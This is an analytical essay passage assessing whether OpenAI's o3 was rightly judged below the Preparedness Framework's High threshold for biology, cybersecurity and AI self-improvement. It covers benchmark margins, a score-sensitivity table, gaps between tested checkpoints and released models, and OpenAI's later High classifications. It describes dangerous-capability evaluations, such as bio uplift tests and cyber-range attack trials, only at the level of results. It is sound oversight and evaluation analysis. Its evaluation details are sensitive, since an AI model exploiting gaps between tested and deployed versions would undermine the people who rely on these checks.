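o3 came closest to High in biology, where OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of that level. On the tacit knowledge questions, o3 scored higher than at least four-fifths of the PhD experts and about 3 points below their consensus score. OpenAI wrote these questions with a biosecurity company and never published them, so o3 could not have found the answers online.

On ProtocolQA, the best o3 score was only 1 point above the median expert's. With 108 questions, a score of 43% has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points. The human scores are uncertain too, because they come from only 19 scientists.

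OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) later reported that the 43% score had fallen after further work to remove contamination, and that every model, including o3, was now below the median expert. The revision supports OpenAI's conclusion, but it also shows that the published score could be off by more than the 1 point that had separated o3 from the median expert.

The other two tests are less useful for judging the margin. Even GPT-4o, a much older model, beat the average human score on the virology questions, so beating that score cannot be a sign of High capability. OpenAI also says the long-form questions are reaching saturation, meaning they are becoming too easy to show differences between strong models.

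The larger problem is that these tests compare o3 with experts, while the High threshold concerns help for people with only basic training. A direct test would give some novices the model and others only the tools available in 2021, then compare their success on laboratory tasks. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second succeeded, the model would have raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. OpenAI reports no such experiment for o3.

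A model could be worse than an expert and still help a novice a great deal. It could also match experts on written questions but be of little use to someone without practical laboratory skills. Epoch AI likewise concludes in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that existing evaluations provide only limited information about the real danger.

#### Cybersecurity

The cyber range is the better test of whether a model can automate whole operations, which is one half of the High definition. o3 solved neither network when given only the goal, or the goal and a rough plan. It succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the attack code.

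For the larger network, an imitation of a small online retailer, OpenAI ran 30 trials in each setup. With no successes in 30 trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 10%, because

1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

Even a 5% success rate would matter, because an attacker who made 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. But OpenAI also tracked how far the models got. Without help, they did not get very far, and with the rough plan, they got stuck trying to run their own code on the web server. A model close to succeeding would probably have got further, so the failures are fairly strong evidence against High on this part of the definition.

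The hacking puzzles are closer to the part about vulnerabilities, but they make it harder to judge how far o3 fell below High. OpenAI's stated reason is that o3 did not "sufficiently succeed" on the professional puzzles, but OpenAI does not say how much success would have been sufficient.

In the deep research card, OpenAI placed that model below the high-risk threshold of the framework's first version despite its 70% score with browsing. If a similar standard applied in April, o3's 59% was at least 11 points below the threshold. AI Lab Watch cites the 70% as a reason for concern but mistakenly says deep research had no internet access.

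*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, calls the High cybersecurity threshold vague. It also points out that AI might greatly help human hackers before it automates their work. A model could therefore be quite dangerous and still fall below the threshold.

#### AI self-improvement

OpenAI's conclusion is easiest to accept for AI self-improvement, because o3 completed fewer than half of the pull request tasks and scored only 18% on the 20 papers in PaperBench.

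o3 scored almost perfectly on the coding interview questions, but OpenAI notes that those take about an hour, while real research projects take from a month to more than a year. Allowing several attempts per task would probably have raised its PaperBench score, but o3 would still have had to improve a great deal to match the mid-career research engineer in the High definition.

### A sensitivity example

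The next table adds 5, 10 and 20 points to some of the published scores. These shifts are illustrations, not estimates of how much o3 changed. The comparison scores help show which conclusions depend on a small difference, but they are not OpenAI's thresholds.

| Evaluation | Comparison score | Published | +5 | +10 | +20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 80% (expert consensus) | 77% | 82% | 87% | 97% |
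| ProtocolQA | 54% (expert consensus) | 43% | 48% | 53% | 63% |
| Professional hacking puzzles | 70% (deep research with browsing, judged below High) | 59% | 64% | 69% | 79% |
| OpenAI pull requests | None | 44% | 49% | 54% | 64% |
| PaperBench | None | 18% | 23% | 28% | 38% |

**A shift of 5 points** would cast doubt on only the biology conclusion. o3 would then beat the expert consensus on tacit knowledge, and OpenAI would find it harder to explain why the model was still only on the cusp of High.

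**A shift of 10 points** would make the finding more doubtful in biology, because o3 would almost match the consensus on ProtocolQA as well. On the hacking puzzles, o3 would still score just below a result that OpenAI had accepted two months earlier.

**A shift of 20 points** would put both biology scores well above the expert consensus. It would also cast doubt on the cybersecurity conclusion, at least for finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In AI self-improvement, o3 would solve 64% of the pull requests, which might justify a deep dive, but its PaperBench score of 38% would still suggest that it struggled with open-ended research.

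The cyber range does not fit this table because o3 started from zero. Any success without the solver code would have removed one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for its cybersecurity finding, even if the average score had barely changed.

A real change would not affect every test equally. The models compared in earlier sections sometimes differed by more than 10 points on a single test, but those were separate models or versions from different stages of training. A 20-point shift between a launch candidate and the model released soon afterwards seems very unlikely unless the earlier version had a specific fault, such as in formatting or tool use.

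### The final tests on the launch candidates

The final automated round is OpenAI's strongest evidence that its finding applies to the released model. If OpenAI released the weights it had just tested, s is zero for those tests. If it made a few late changes, s is probably small. An increase large enough to reverse the conclusion on AI self-improvement would be especially surprising.

This evidence also makes METR's tests of earlier checkpoints less important to the "below High" finding. METR's time horizon was additional information that none of the Preparedness scores depend on, and most of OpenAI's case for the finding does not rely on METR's work.

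The final round is less decisive in biology because the launch candidates refused the operational planning questions. For those questions, and for the ProtocolQA score of 43%, OpenAI relied on helpful-only models whose link to the launch candidate is unclear.

The tacit knowledge score is more useful because OpenAI attributes it to the launch candidate, which makes a large error from a change of version less likely. But it also means that a model very close to release scored within about 3 points of the expert consensus. The main uncertainty for this test is how the score relates to the High threshold, and that uncertainty would remain even if the tested and released weights were identical.

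### The first models OpenAI treated as High

OpenAI's later decisions give a rough indication of how far o3 was below the High threshold. On 17 July 2025, three months after o3's release, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry. This appears to have been OpenAI's first High classification, since the company described its previous models as still on the cusp. ChatGPT agent can do web research and use a browser and a terminal, and OpenAI describes its model as part of the same family as o3.

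OpenAI did not have definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It called the decision precautionary and explained that several improvements that each seemed minor could together take a model over the threshold. The same reasoning applies to changes made between a checkpoint and a release.

On the four automated biology tests that OpenAI had used for o3, the two models' results were similar:

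- **Long-form questions:** Both scored above 20% at every stage.
- **Virology troubleshooting:** ChatGPT agent did no better than earlier models.
- **ProtocolQA:** ChatGPT agent had the highest score, but it was still below the median expert's 42%.
- **Tacit knowledge:** Both remained below the expert consensus of 80%.

These results alone can hardly explain why OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High and not o3. For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI also had evidence from seven experts who each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They saw substantial potential for it to help users, especially those with some laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set back even a semi-experienced user by months.

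The biosecurity organization SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent performed at about o3's level on tasks that did not benefit much from consulting several sources, but better on tasks that did. ChatGPT agent answered four of ten very difficult biology questions correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because SecureBio deliberately chose questions that o3 usually got wrong.

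ChatGPT agent's classification suggests that o3's margin below the High threshold in biology was small, and that automated tests like those in the April card could not measure that margin reliably. It does not prove that o3 had already reached High, because ChatGPT agent was better than o3 at finding and combining obscure information, which could make a real difference to a novice.

OpenAI may also have become more cautious. In April, it treated o3 as below High although the model was close to the threshold, but in July it treated a slightly stronger model as High without definitive proof. Under the July approach, it might have classified o3 differently on the same evidence. At about that time, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI also began to say that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*.

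New cybersecurity evidence did not come until July 2025, when OpenAI tested o3 again for comparison with ChatGPT agent. It introduced a harder set of hacking puzzles, on which models scored roughly 30–50% lower. The two models did about equally well, and OpenAI placed both below High. OpenAI does not say which version of o3 it tested, but the result gives some further support to the April finding.

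OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (5 March 2026) describes GPT-5.4 Thinking as the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for High cybersecurity capability. The safeguards built on those for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model, so OpenAI had probably already treated that model as High. The gap of more than ten months between o3 and GPT-5.4 Thinking is consistent with o3 being further below the High threshold in cybersecurity than in biology. The gap is only a rough guide, because it also depends on how quickly OpenAI's models improved and how strictly the company applied its threshold.

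### Wrong findings and weakly supported findings

A finding can be correct even if the evidence for it is poor. AI Lab Watch gives the example of Meta, which concluded from its own tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking abilities. Other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation and raised the score on one set of tasks from 5% to 100%. The model still lacked dangerous hacking abilities, so Meta's conclusion was right, although its tests did not support it.

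The same is true of the argument about o3. If someone were 90% confident in each of the three premises, and the premises were independent, the chance that all three were true would be

0.9³ ≈ 0.73

This is not the probability that the released o3 was below High. The model could have been below High even if the tests had missed some of its abilities or it had improved after OpenAI tested it.

No public evidence shows that the finding was wrong, and critics have not produced a test in which o3 clearly met the High definition. In July 2025, OpenAI still described its earlier models as on the cusp of High, and it labeled o4-mini, released on the same day as o3, as not High in biology. Both are OpenAI's own judgments, so they do not independently confirm the finding.

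A stronger argument is that the finding was less well supported than the card implied. OpenAI announced a single result for all three categories without saying how confident it was in each. In AI self-improvement, that result would hold even if the scores were far off. But in biology, OpenAI was relying on a launch candidate that had nearly matched the expert consensus on one test, and it did not publish the score that would have changed its conclusion.
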